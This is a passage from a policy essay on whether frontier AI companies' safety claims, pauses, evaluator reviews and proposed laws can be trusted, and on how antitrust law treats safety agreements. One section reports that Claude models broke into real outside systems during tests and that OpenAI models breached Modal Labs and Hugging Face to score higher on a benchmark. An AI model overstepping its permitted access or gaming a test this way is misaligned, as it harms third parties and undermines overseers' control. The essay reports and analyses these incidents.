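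Both men could be right, because Amodei was describing a company's position in a race and Lifland was describing the progress of the technology. A six-week delay might lose Anthropic customers if a competitor releases a better model first, but barely postpone dangerous AI. The estimate of two to three days also leaves out the benefit Anthropic said it wanted. If better security prevents the theft of the model, the delay will have been worthwhile even if it hardly slows AI.

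Anthropic also said that, as an experiment, it would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research to make future models more capable. This wait is shorter than six weeks, but it directly slows the use of AI to build better AI, and it applies again with each new model. Lifland estimated that keeping it up throughout the period of rapid progress would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. For the 60-to-90-day wait that Amodei wants governments to require, the estimated delays were about two months and three and a half to five months, respectively. These estimates come from a model with wide uncertainty, but they are a good reason not to judge a precaution by its length alone.

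Outsiders cannot yet confirm that the pretraining delay was a sacrifice. One commenter on the LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether it was safety-washing, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining other models and planned to use its computers for later stages of training anyway. Another replied that the company was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety, and a third thought that an employee would expose a fake pause. These are guesses, but an evaluator with access to Anthropic's systems and records could settle the question by comparing the schedule before and after the decision, checking what the computers did during the pause, and asking which security improvements had to be finished before training could begin.

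Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, had asked for something similar in September, after both companies temporarily slowed some of their work. He told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing", and that companies should use the extra time to install serious preventive controls.

Amodei argues that Anthropic's record as a whole shows that it makes sacrifices for its principles. In a reply to Calvin that Mowshowitz reprinted, he cited its support for California's SB 53 when regulation was unpopular, its strict filters against biological weapons, and several other examples. Calvin had pointed to $500 billion in computing deals and heavy spending on AI to speed up AI research, which Amodei called ordinary business. Mowshowitz agreed that Anthropic's choices had involved sacrifices, but thought that other legitimate considerations had forced those choices in several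 cases. Such sacrifices are good evidence of sincerity only if the company had a real alternative.

### Can outsiders check it?

In the August *Risk Report*, Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals their developers did not intend. METR examined that argument in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk had probably been low in July, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

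This endorsement is much weaker than a headline like "METR agrees risk is low" would suggest. A model that is safe only because it lacks the ability to do harm becomes less safe as it grows more capable, and its safety doesn't come from the company's research. Officials should therefore ask evaluators for their reasons as well as their conclusions.

METR did this review under tight restrictions. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have redacted the review or blocked its publication. Jurkovic and colleagues reported that Anthropic redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions. Examples omitted from the public report also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so people who read only the public version would have been too optimistic, with no way to know it.

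A company's power to veto a review matters even when the company doesn't use it. If developers can block critical reviews, the reviews that are published will tend to be favorable, and the public won't know how many were blocked. Anthropic's later agreement with METR was better in this respect. METR had much more access to the company's data and could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether the redacted material affected its findings.

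METR used that right in November, when it disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative about how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic replied that it was removing confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". That is a respectable safety reason, but a company protecting its trade secrets would want the same redactions. Readers could see METR's main conclusions but had to trust its account of the evidence.

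The arrangement did allow METR to disagree in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR accepted that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR (2026) had been more critical in May, finding that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR updated that review to account for changes Anthropic planned to make.

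Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that none of this amounts to real oversight, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives METR. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a research center that hosts some of those employees. Karpf expects the pay gap to make the problem worse, since evaluators who earn a fifth as much as the engineers working beside them will eventually apply for the engineers' jobs.

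METR's published criticisms show that it doesn't approve everything automatically. Gyges's point about authority still applies, though, because METR can embarrass Anthropic but cannot make it do anything. The legal requirement Amodei proposes would at least stop a company from dismissing evaluators when their findings became inconvenient.

### Does the company publish against its interest?

A company's good news about itself is weak evidence, since a careless company would publish it too. Admissions that damage its reputation deserve more attention. Anthropic made a serious one on July 30, 2026, when it disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real outside systems in three cases during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had connected them to the internet.

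Anthropic had found the three cases by having AI agents search about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, its staff discovered a batch the search had missed, which contained a fourth case from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million of them, about 2 percent, for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

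Anthropic's explanation of the incidents became less flattering over time. In a letter to Congress, it blamed the faulty setup rather than the models' goals. According to Mowshowitz, it later walked this back, and Amodei conceded that the company could have handled the matter better. In the September assessment, Anthropic judged the models' behavior misaligned. It concluded that they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, though it found no attempt to conceal what they had done.

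In a similar incident at OpenAI, the company's models broke into the systems of Modal Labs and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, to score higher on a cybersecurity test. In Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman described it as the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced OpenAI to pause training. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and, for several weeks, some of the riskier exercises it used to train them.

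These disclosures may have partly served the companies' interests. The victims might have discovered the intrusions themselves, which would have made silence look worse. Describing a model that can break into companies unaided also advertises its abilities and supports the companies' request for permission to slow down together. These motives could explain why a company would announce an incident, but not why it would volunteer that its first search had missed a batch of transcripts, or that a break-in had gone unnoticed for about seven months. Those details make Anthropic look careless, so they are better evidence of candor than the announcement.

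Anthropic's risk reports contain other admissions of this sort. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists several from the August 2026 edition, including that the company had trained a model directly on misaligned behavior during a production run, and that it had let agents with access to sensitive resources work without monitoring. The company has also slightly raised its overall risk rating. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, rated the risk of misaligned actions that could contribute to a catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible". The August 2026 edition rated it "low". The two reports cover different models, but a company that only wanted to reassure people would have kept the lower rating.

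Companies now have less choice about disclosure. In October the Trump administration's Super Intelligence Force, which Ferguson co-chairs, announced that all AI companies must immediately report and fix such incidents. Officials should get more complete information, but they will learn less about a company's character from the fact that it reported an incident.

### Safety claims as consumer promises

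The FTC has begun to examine whether Anthropic's and OpenAI's safety claims were true. Its investigation started in the summer of 2026, and on October 14 it sent the companies civil subpoenas of more than 50 pages each, demanding documents about security incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. A spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas to CBS News (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). Walker (2026), in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*, linked the investigation to scrutiny of incidents that the companies had not previously disclosed.

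The agency also asked for marketing materials, Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop*. It can compare what the companies told customers with their own records. The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices without any new AI law. Under its long-standing policy, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. A practice is unfair if it causes consumers substantial harm that they cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh.

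These standards are much easier to apply to some safety claims than to others. If a company advertised that it tested every model before release but had skipped the tests, the FTC would have a straightforward case. OpenAI's 20 percent pledge would be harder to challenge, since the agency would have to show that people chose ChatGPT partly because of how OpenAI allocated its computing power. Anthropic's changes to its scaling policy would be harder still, because the company announced them and a customer who signed up afterward would struggle to claim that the old version had misled them. The break-ins also hurt organizations that may never have bought anything from Anthropic, so the FTC might have to rely on unfairness rather than deception.

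A subpoena is a demand for evidence, and the agency may find that the companies told the truth. Anthropic has warned that the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models. Enforcement could also make the companies less forthcoming. A developer that fears a deception case can protect itself by keeping its promises, but also by making fewer of them or wording them too vaguely to be proved false. The FTC could reduce this risk by pursuing specific false statements and leaving alone companies that missed an ambitious target and admitted it.

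A group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws on the day the FTC sent its subpoenas. They alleged that the company had misled users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot. Their case avoids one of the difficulties with the computing pledge, because many parents consider a product's safety when deciding whether to let their children use it.

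## Whether the rules companies propose keep rivals out

Frontier developers propose safety rules that they and their competitors would have to follow, and critics suspect them of choosing rules that newcomers cannot afford. In October 2026 *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Within days, David Sacks, a technology investor who advises President Trump, warned that the bill would burden startups, while safety advocates complained that it would make a dangerous model harder to stop.

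Both complaints could be right, because a law can cover too many companies and still require too little of them. An official can check a rule's text for the details that determine which companies, if any, it would keep out.

### Studies of capture in AI policy

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines regulatory capture as a policy that harms the public interest and results from industry influence. Successful lobbying therefore does not prove capture, because the rule a company lobbied for may be a good one. A bad rule that legislators wrote without any company's help is not capture either. The definition also covers cases where companies harm the public interest by weakening or preventing a rule. Most people who discuss capture in AI mean only Stigler's version, in which established companies support strict rules to keep newcomers out.

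The team interviewed 17 experts from universities, government and civil society. Fifteen described agenda-setting, in which companies steer officials toward some problems and away from others, or get their own measurements adopted as the standard. Thirteen mentioned direct lobbying, ten mentioned influence over academic research, and nine mentioned control of information that officials need. The experts worried mainly that companies would bring about weak rules, no rules, or rules that served some goals at the expense of others.

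We can learn how influence works from interviews with seventeen people, but not how often it succeeds. The sample also left out company employees, who might have described some of the same meetings as technical advice. Wei and colleagues agree that officials need some of that advice. They also doubt that some accusations of capture are sincere, such as those made by LeCun and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz.

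In a larger study, *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) listed 27 mechanisms of capture in five categories and looked for them in 100 news articles. They used 25 articles to check that the categories worked and 75 from Reuters to count how often each one appeared. They found 249 instances, or about two and a half per article. The most common categories were influence over public debate and what they call "elusion of law", which includes violations and disputed readings of antitrust, privacy, copyright and labor law.

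The total therefore includes behavior that Wei and colleagues would not call capture, such as violating copyright, which breaks a rule without changing it in the company's favor. Birhane and colleagues also caution that their study is descriptive and does not measure how much capture occurs. They found that the arguments that most often accompanied these tactics were that regulation stifles innovation, that it creates red tape, and that the national interest is at stake. People use these arguments to oppose rules, so a company hoping to block its competitors with a strict law would have little use for them. Neither study tests the proposals Anthropic has made since June 2026, but both suggest that officials should worry at least as much about companies weakening rules as about companies using them to block competitors.

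### How a safety law could favor its supporters

An established company could use a safety law against its competitors in several ways. It could ask for a low coverage threshold (the revenue, training cost or computing power above which a law applies to a developer), so that small companies had to comply too. It could support duties it already performs, so that only its competitors faced new expenses. It could get its own tests adopted as the official ones, or make sure friendly evaluators graded them. If officials could block a model on vague grounds, a company with connections to them might get better treatment than one without. A law that overrode stricter ones elsewhere might also save the company more than it cost.

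California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024, was the first major test. Laws of this kind measure the computing power used to train a model by counting arithmetic operations, known as FLOP. SB 1047 would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million to train. It could also have covered a company that spent more than $10 million heavily modifying such a model. Developers would have needed annual outside audits and could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm.

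OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's 2024 AI safety bill, SB 1047, which they should have welcomed if strict rules mainly protect large developers. Anthropic asked legislators to drop most enforcement that would happen before any harm occurred, won several changes, and then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, partly because he thought smaller, specialized models could be just as dangerous as the expensive ones it covered. His objection applies to any threshold that exempts small companies, since it may also exempt some dangerous models.

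SB 53, in force since January 2026, keeps the threshold of 10²⁶ operations but places most of its duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish and follow a safety framework, summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, and report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The law doesn't let officials block a model. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has the same revenue threshold but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois's SB 315 will also require large frontier developers to have annual independent audits from 2028. In his June essay, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had helped pass all three laws.

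In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft that would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In July they drew on it for a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would require audits and transparency reports, according to Baeza Garcia's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026). The Act would place greater duties on larger developers, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). By mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

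Anthropic's proposed rules would apply to a developer only if its models take more than 10²⁵ operations to train and it either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The financial condition is in the detailed framework (Anthropic, 2026) released with Amodei's June essay, in which he mentioned only computing power.

These developers would have to publish a safety framework, issue a risk report at least every six months, and hire an independent evaluator. Anthropic already does most of this, so the law would add little to its costs, while a competitor that does none of it would have to start. This would give Anthropic an advantage, but only over companies with a great deal of money.

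### Four developers and three thresholds

Training a model with 10²⁵ operations would take about 7 million chip-hours and cost about $14 million. Training one at California's threshold of 10²⁶ would cost about $140 million. These estimates assume that a chip rents for $2 an hour and performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training, which is roughly what Nvidia's H100 achieves. They exclude salaries and failed experiments.

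The table applies three of the thresholds to four hypothetical developers. The fourth publishes open-weight models and belongs to a large advertising company.

| Developer | Training operations | Annual finances | SB 1047 | SB 53 | Anthropic's June framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | 10²⁷ | $20 billion in AI revenue | Covered | Full duties | Covered |
| Mid-sized lab | 2 × 10²⁶ | $300 million in AI revenue, $900 million on research | Covered | Basic duties | Not covered |
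| Startup | 2 × 10²⁵ | $40 million in AI revenue, $80 million on research | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Open-weight publisher | 3 × 10²⁶ | $50 billion in group revenue, almost none from AI; $5 billion on AI research | Covered | Full duties | Covered |

The startup's training run costs about $28 million and exceeds Anthropic's computing threshold. The startup is exempt from the rules only because it earns and spends too little. If Congress adopted the computing threshold alone, the startup would have to do everything the frontier developer does.

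Under SB 53 the mid-sized lab has only basic duties, such as publishing a short report on each new frontier model and reporting critical incidents. Under Anthropic's framework it has no duties now, but all of the framework's duties would apply at once if its research budget grew from $900 million to $1.1 billion. If compliance cost $10 million a year, that would be about 1 percent of the new budget, a nuisance that would hardly keep the lab from competing. The FRONTIER Act's tiers could phase in the duties more gradually.

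SB 53 covers the open-weight publisher fully because it counts the revenue of the whole corporate group. Anthropic's framework counts only revenue from AI, but it still covers the publisher because of its research budget. An independent charity that spent $400 million a year to release the same model would have basic duties in California and none under Anthropic's framework. People who downloaded the model could do the same things with it whichever organization released it. In this case the thresholds favor the smaller organization and somewhat reduce safety, whereas a company trying to keep small competitors out would want thresholds that put them at a disadvantage.

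### Sacks's charge and threshold drift

Sacks has accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture since at least October 2025, when he wrote that its strategy was based on fear-mongering. He conceded that some ideas in the leaked bill could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but predicted that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He objected that the bill treats any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as a frontier model.

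Sacks has a point about the computing threshold. The research group Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4, one of the most capable models of 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train. Only a few companies could reach the threshold then, but it is now well below what the most capable models use. Reaching it will also get cheaper. If the cost of each operation fell by 30 percent a year, the $14 million training run would cost about $2.3 million after five years. Anthropic's threshold is also ten times lower than California's, which makes the problem worse.

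His prediction is much weaker if the bill also has a financial condition. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), an Anthropic spokesperson said the bill represents the June framework's proposals. The framework's $500 million revenue threshold rises with inflation, but AI companies' revenue is growing much faster than prices, so more of them will cross it each year. Even so, a company with $500 million in AI revenue is not a struggling startup. The bill would cover "most of Silicon Valley" only if Congress dropped the financial condition or most companies there met it.

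Anthropic also wants an agency to review the thresholds at least once a year, with advice from industry and others. These reviews could correct the drift, but the companies already covered would have the most reason to take part. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) warns that regulation tends over time to reflect the preferences of concentrated industry groups, which have more money and more at stake than the public does.

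Raising the threshold every year may not be the right answer, because it could exempt dangerous models. If 10²⁶ operations produce a model that can help someone make a biological weapon, that model will still be dangerous when training it costs a tenth as much and a small company can build it. Keeping the threshold fixed would cover that company, which is good for safety but is what Sacks fears. Anthropic suggests that a threshold based on what a model can do may eventually make more sense, because dangerous models may come to need less computing. That would address the danger more directly, but a developer might have to pay for tests to learn whether the law applied to it.

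### Testing Amodei's reply

In an August 2026 exchange with the investor Gavin Baker, Amodei called it a false choice to say that regulation concentrates AI in a few companies while a lack of regulation spreads it widely. He argued that good institutions can take power away from the strong, much as courts protect vulnerable people better than mobs do. As evidence that Anthropic's proposals help smaller companies, he cited the exemptions in SB 53 and SB 1047, and tests that are stricter for frontier models than for less capable ones.

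The bills' texts mostly support him. He overstated in writing that they completely exempt companies below a certain revenue or training cost, because SB 53 imposes basic duties on any developer that trains a model above its computing threshold. But those duties are light, and a company that can pay for such a model can afford them.

Amodei also argued that slowing only the best models would help the companies trying to catch up. In November he listed five elements of a possible law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, speed limits on the use of AI to improve AI, and pacing the frontier. The last two go well beyond the June framework. They are likely to get more attention in the next Congress because Democrats take control of both houses in January, as Stanton (2026) noted in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*.

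Sacks called the November plan regulatory capture too, Axios reported. The speed limits give him a better argument than the thresholds do. Suppose a leader is six months ahead of a challenger, and a rule limits how quickly the leader can improve. The challenger catches up, as Amodei says it will, but then the same limit keeps it from moving ahead. The leader still has more customers and more data centers, so it might be content with a tie. Whether this protects the leader depends on how long the limit lasts and how easily customers can switch. Holding back the challenger is also partly the purpose of the rule, because a limit that let the challenger race ahead would not slow AI.

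His reply leaves out the many small companies that build products on someone else's model. They would be exempt from the rules, but frontier developers could pass compliance costs on to them. Suppose compliance costs Anthropic $100 million a year and it adds all of that to its prices. At its current revenue of about $68 billion a year, prices would rise by about 0.15 percent. A startup that spends $1 million a year on Claude would pay about $1,500 more.

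Waiting could hurt the startup more. If evaluators spend two months examining a new model before release, the startup has to do without it. Meanwhile, the developer may use the model internally and sell a competing product. The 60-to-90-day wait that Amodei wants governments to require would not close this gap, because it applies to using a new model to build the next one. Safety testing gives frontier developers this advantage even when the law exempts every small company. Officials could reduce it by limiting internal commercial use until testing is over.

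### Open-weight models

Open-source advocates raise a different objection, that a rule can treat every developer alike and still be impossible for some to follow. During the debate over SB 1047, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li objected to the bill's shutdown requirement and argued that holding developers responsible for other people's misuse would discourage them from sharing models. The final text required developers to be able to shut down only the copies they controlled, but they still had to take reasonable care that modified versions would not cause a catastrophe.

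In his August reply, Amodei promised to leave room for open-weight models while addressing their specific risks. He supported testing them as they get closer to the frontier, an approach the Trump administration was reportedly considering. Anthropic's June framework is harder on open-weight models than his reply implies, because its proposed agency could, in extreme cases, require a developer to restrict access to a model already in use. Anthropic could comply by turning off a service, but a publisher of open weights could not comply.

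Safeguards create a similar problem. Under Anthropic's proposal, an agency could act if a model posed a significant risk of catastrophe even with its safeguards in place. A developer that runs its own model can block dangerous requests, but anyone who downloads an open model can remove its training to refuse them. Anthropic also wants the agency to hold models of equivalent capabilities to the same standards, but those standards would be harder for an open model to meet.

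This does favor Anthropic, which sells access to closed models, but the difference in danger is real. If an open model can help someone make a biological weapon, the developer's inability to withdraw it is a good reason for more caution before release, but it doesn't justify restricting open models that lack such abilities. An official can separate the two cases by asking whether a rule requires evidence of a specific danger or applies merely because a model is open. Anthropic's framework requires such evidence, which makes it better than a general restriction on open weights. The framework also applies only to developers that meet a financial condition, which would exempt most small publishers.

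### The leaked bill

The draft that *Politico* published on October 16 was weaker than the June framework. Bot Mutiny reported that, under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or the model's escape from its developer's control.

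Anthropic took the figures from California's laws. SB 53 uses them to define the risks that a developer must assess in advance, but under the bill they would be part of what the government had to prove before it could act. The word "imminent" would make that even harder to prove, because an official may know that a model could help attackers without knowing that an attack is about to happen.

The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal court to block the model. According to *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026), the court would decide every question without deferring to the department or the independent evaluators. The court would have to consider the harm blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Calvin, the safety advocate who had criticized Anthropic's scaling policy, pointed out that the bill did not tell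 the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and certify their own qualifications. Developers could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the results, but a developer could still hire a different evaluator the next year. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI predicted that auditors would compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. Anthropic itself had warned in June about companies shopping for lenient evaluators. It suggested that agencies rate evaluators and assign highly rated ones at random, and that the government explore licensing them.

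The R Street Institute argues that an evaluator who approved unsafe products would lose credibility and business, and it cites credit-rating agencies as an example. They are a poor example, because before the 2008 financial crisis the sellers of mortgage securities paid the agencies for ratings, and the agencies gave their highest ratings to many securities that later failed.

The bill would also override SB 53, RAISE and SB 315, which Anthropic helped pass, but not child safety laws. The FRONTIER Act would do much the same, but Hashim reports that Anthropic's draft would also prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. The draft would not let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model, so Congress would have to pass another law if the rules became outdated.

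In June, Anthropic had opposed any preemption unless Congress passed a regime at least as strong as the strongest measures in its own framework. The leaked bill hardly meets that condition, because it allows self-certified evaluators and limits the government's power. The condition is also weak, because it compares a federal law with Anthropic's proposal rather than with the state laws it would replace. For example, the framework allows 15 days to report a critical incident and New York allows 72 hours, so a federal law could satisfy the condition and still give companies in New York five times as long to report.

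These provisions would do little to keep rivals out. Cheap audits and a high bar for blocking a model help every developer the bill covers, including Anthropic's competitors. Hashim attributes the draft to Anthropic's fear of a capricious administration, and quotes Mowshowitz's view that Anthropic worries more about the government enforcing rules against the company than about whether it can enforce them against everyone.

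That fear is reasonable. The administration had already told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and a hearing before a judge is a sensible protection against officials who punish companies they dislike. But a court could provide that protection while still giving weight to an evaluator's findings and considering the harm on both sides. The bill's provisions on those two points also protect developers from justified intervention.

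The draft was better than the FRONTIER Act on some points. Hashim praises the draft's provisions on company security, models that escape containment, and automated AI research. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs conceded that the preemption language was "not precise enough" and said the company would revise it. In the bootlegger theory, safety advocates unwittingly help large companies, but here they had done the most to expose the draft's weaknesses.

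### Lobbying for weaker rules

Like Anthropic's, OpenAI's private lobbying has looked different from its public position. In June 2023, a month after Altman proposed licensing to the Senate, *Time* reported that OpenAI had lobbied European officials in 2022 not to class its general-purpose models as "high risk" under the EU's AI Act, a label that would have brought strict requirements. Small companies do this too. Birhane and colleagues cite Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs who became a Mistral shareholder and adviser.

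Preemption especially helps a company that wants weaker rules, because the company can support a federal safety law and get rid of state laws at the same time. OpenAI published a federal proposal in June 2026, eight days before Anthropic's. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, observed that OpenAI had specified the preemption of state laws far more fully than the tests, the thresholds or the bodies that would assess its models. If Congress enacted such a plan, the state laws would stop applying immediately, while the federal protections would depend on work that officials had not yet done.

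A federal law can have this problem even when its safety provisions are good. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (July 2026) called the Obernolte-Trahan draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good as written because it preempted so many state laws. The draft could have displaced all three state laws on frontier developers, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Companies have a legitimate complaint about complying with many different state laws, and a small company with few lawyers would benefit most from a single standard. But this complaint supports replacing state laws with a federal law of similar strength, not preempting every state law without a federal replacement, which Amodei says most of the industry wanted in early 2026.

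Companies can also delay rules by asking for more evidence. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) compares this with earlier campaigns, including the tobacco industry's, in which companies disputed evidence or demanded more of it until long after regulation was needed. AI companies have an unusual advantage because they hold much of the evidence themselves. Requests for evidence are sometimes sincere, though. Amodei wrote that Anthropic supported only transparency rules at first because rules written before the risks were clear might have missed the most important risks. A sincere company would support rules that produce the missing evidence, as Anthropic did with SB 53. A company that opposes disclosure rules as well as stricter ones is probably trying to delay.

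The AI industry funds both sides of the debate over regulation. Birhane and colleagues mention a political fund backed by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, that pledged tens of millions of dollars to promote industry-friendly policies. The fund's first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to a group that supports AI safeguards. Each company presumably expects to benefit from the rules it prefers, so the size of a donation is little evidence of which rules would serve the public.

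By August 2026 the Trump administration was regularly preventing the release of frontier models without specifying its criteria, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), a group that advocates AI regulation. After experiencing this, some executives who had supported Trump's deregulation wanted formal rules, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation*. Their reasons were self-interested, but clear criteria would help small developers even more. A new company may not know whom to ask when officials hold up its model, whereas a large one can send its chief executive to the White House to find out why.

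## How antitrust law treats a safety defense

Frontier developers can lobby together for a safety law without breaking antitrust law. They take a much bigger legal risk if they agree among themselves to do what such a law would require, even if they believe the agreement makes AI safer. American courts give competitors little or no credit for protecting the public when they do it by competing less.

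### What the Sherman Act forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law since 1890, bans every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". The Supreme Court has long held that Congress meant to ban only unreasonable restraints. A literal reading would outlaw most business contracts, because a baker who promises tomorrow's bread to one restaurant can't sell it to another.

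Courts consider some agreements between competitors so harmful that they are illegal in themselves, or "per se". These include agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output, and a good motive does not excuse them. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) gives the example of two developers that agree on a minimum price for their safest models. Even if they did it to keep funding safety research, a judge would probably not consider how they spent the money.

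Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, based on their actual effect on competition. The plaintiff must first show harm, such as higher prices or slower innovation. The companies can answer with a benefit to competition, such as a better product that neither could make alone. The plaintiff can still win by showing that the companies could have achieved the benefit in a less harmful way. Suppose three developers write a common set of safety tests and publish their results. Customers can then compare the models more easily, which helps competition. If the three also agree that none will release a model without the others' consent, a plaintiff can point out that the tests would be just as useful without that promise.

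The Justice Department, the FTC and state attorneys general can all sue, and so can customers and competitors. A private plaintiff who proves $100 million in damages normally collects $300 million. A promise from federal officials not to challenge an agreement therefore only partly protects the companies.

### The engineers who would not discuss fees

The most important decision for defending such an agreement on safety grounds is the U.S. Supreme Court's *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society had 69,000 members, about 12,000 of them consulting engineers. Its code of ethics forbade its members to discuss fees until a client had chosen an engineer. If a client insisted on comparing prices first, the engineer had to withdraw.

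The society argued that competitive bidding would produce unrealistically low bids, leading the winners to cut corners and endanger the public. The trial court rejected this defense without deciding whether the prediction was true, and the Supreme Court agreed that it didn't need to. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote the opinion, which Lumen Learning's *Cases* (2014) reprints in shortened form. He accepted that competition might lead some suppliers to sell defective products. But Congress had judged that competition generally improves products, including their safety, and Stevens held that this policy "precludes inquiry into the question whether competition is good or bad". He also noted that the ban could protect the public as the society claimed only if it kept fees up, which means the society's defense came close to admitting the harm.

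The claim that competition drives AI developers into a race to the bottom has the same structure. An antitrust enforcer can reject it without judging how dangerous AI is, and better evidence of the danger would not help the companies. This spares judges from deciding how much competition each industry can safely bear, but it also means they give the same answer whether the danger is small or enormous.

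Felstead suggests that a court might treat AI differently because its worst harms would fall largely on people who had no part in the transaction. This argument has some merit, because Stevens relied on customers' freedom to choose a better offer, and a customer has little reason to pay extra to protect strangers. But a collapsing bridge can also kill strangers, and the Court expressly refused to make an exception for large projects that affect public safety.

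The decision still leaves companies some freedom. Section 1 applies only to agreements, so an engineer could decide alone not to discuss fees, and a client could prefer quality to a low price. The Court also said that ethical rules can sometimes promote competition, and that the society could ask the trial court to allow a narrower rule against deceptively low bids. A shared rule against misleading safety claims would be a fair equivalent for AI developers, since customers choose better when they can trust sellers' claims. Justices Harry Blackmun and William Rehnquist agreed with the result but not with all of Stevens's reasoning. Blackmun wanted to leave more room for professional rules that reduce competition somewhat.

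### Safety standards used against a rival

Developers could also write safety standards together. One expert in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce survey thought a standard-setting organization might address safety concerns within existing law, but another warned that industries have a long history of using safety to justify anticompetitive standards.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *American Society of Mechanical Engineers, Inc. v. Hydrolevel Corp.* (1982) concerned a boiler safety code that 46 states had adopted. The code included rules for devices that cut off a boiler's fuel when the water runs low, to prevent an explosion. McDonnell & Miller had dominated the market for these devices for decades. In 1971 a newcomer, Hydrolevel, won an important customer with a version that included a time delay.

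A McDonnell & Miller vice president was also vice chairman of the subcommittee that interpreted the code. He and the chairman drafted a letter asking whether a delay in the fuel cutoff was acceptable, and the chairman then wrote the society's reply. The reply implied that the delay was dangerous, although a cutoff with a delay would still stop the fuel in time if it was mounted high enough on the boiler. McDonnell & Miller's salesmen told customers that Hydrolevel's device did not meet the code. As with the letter that AT&T drafted for the Defense Department, a company with a stake in the outcome had used another organization's authority.

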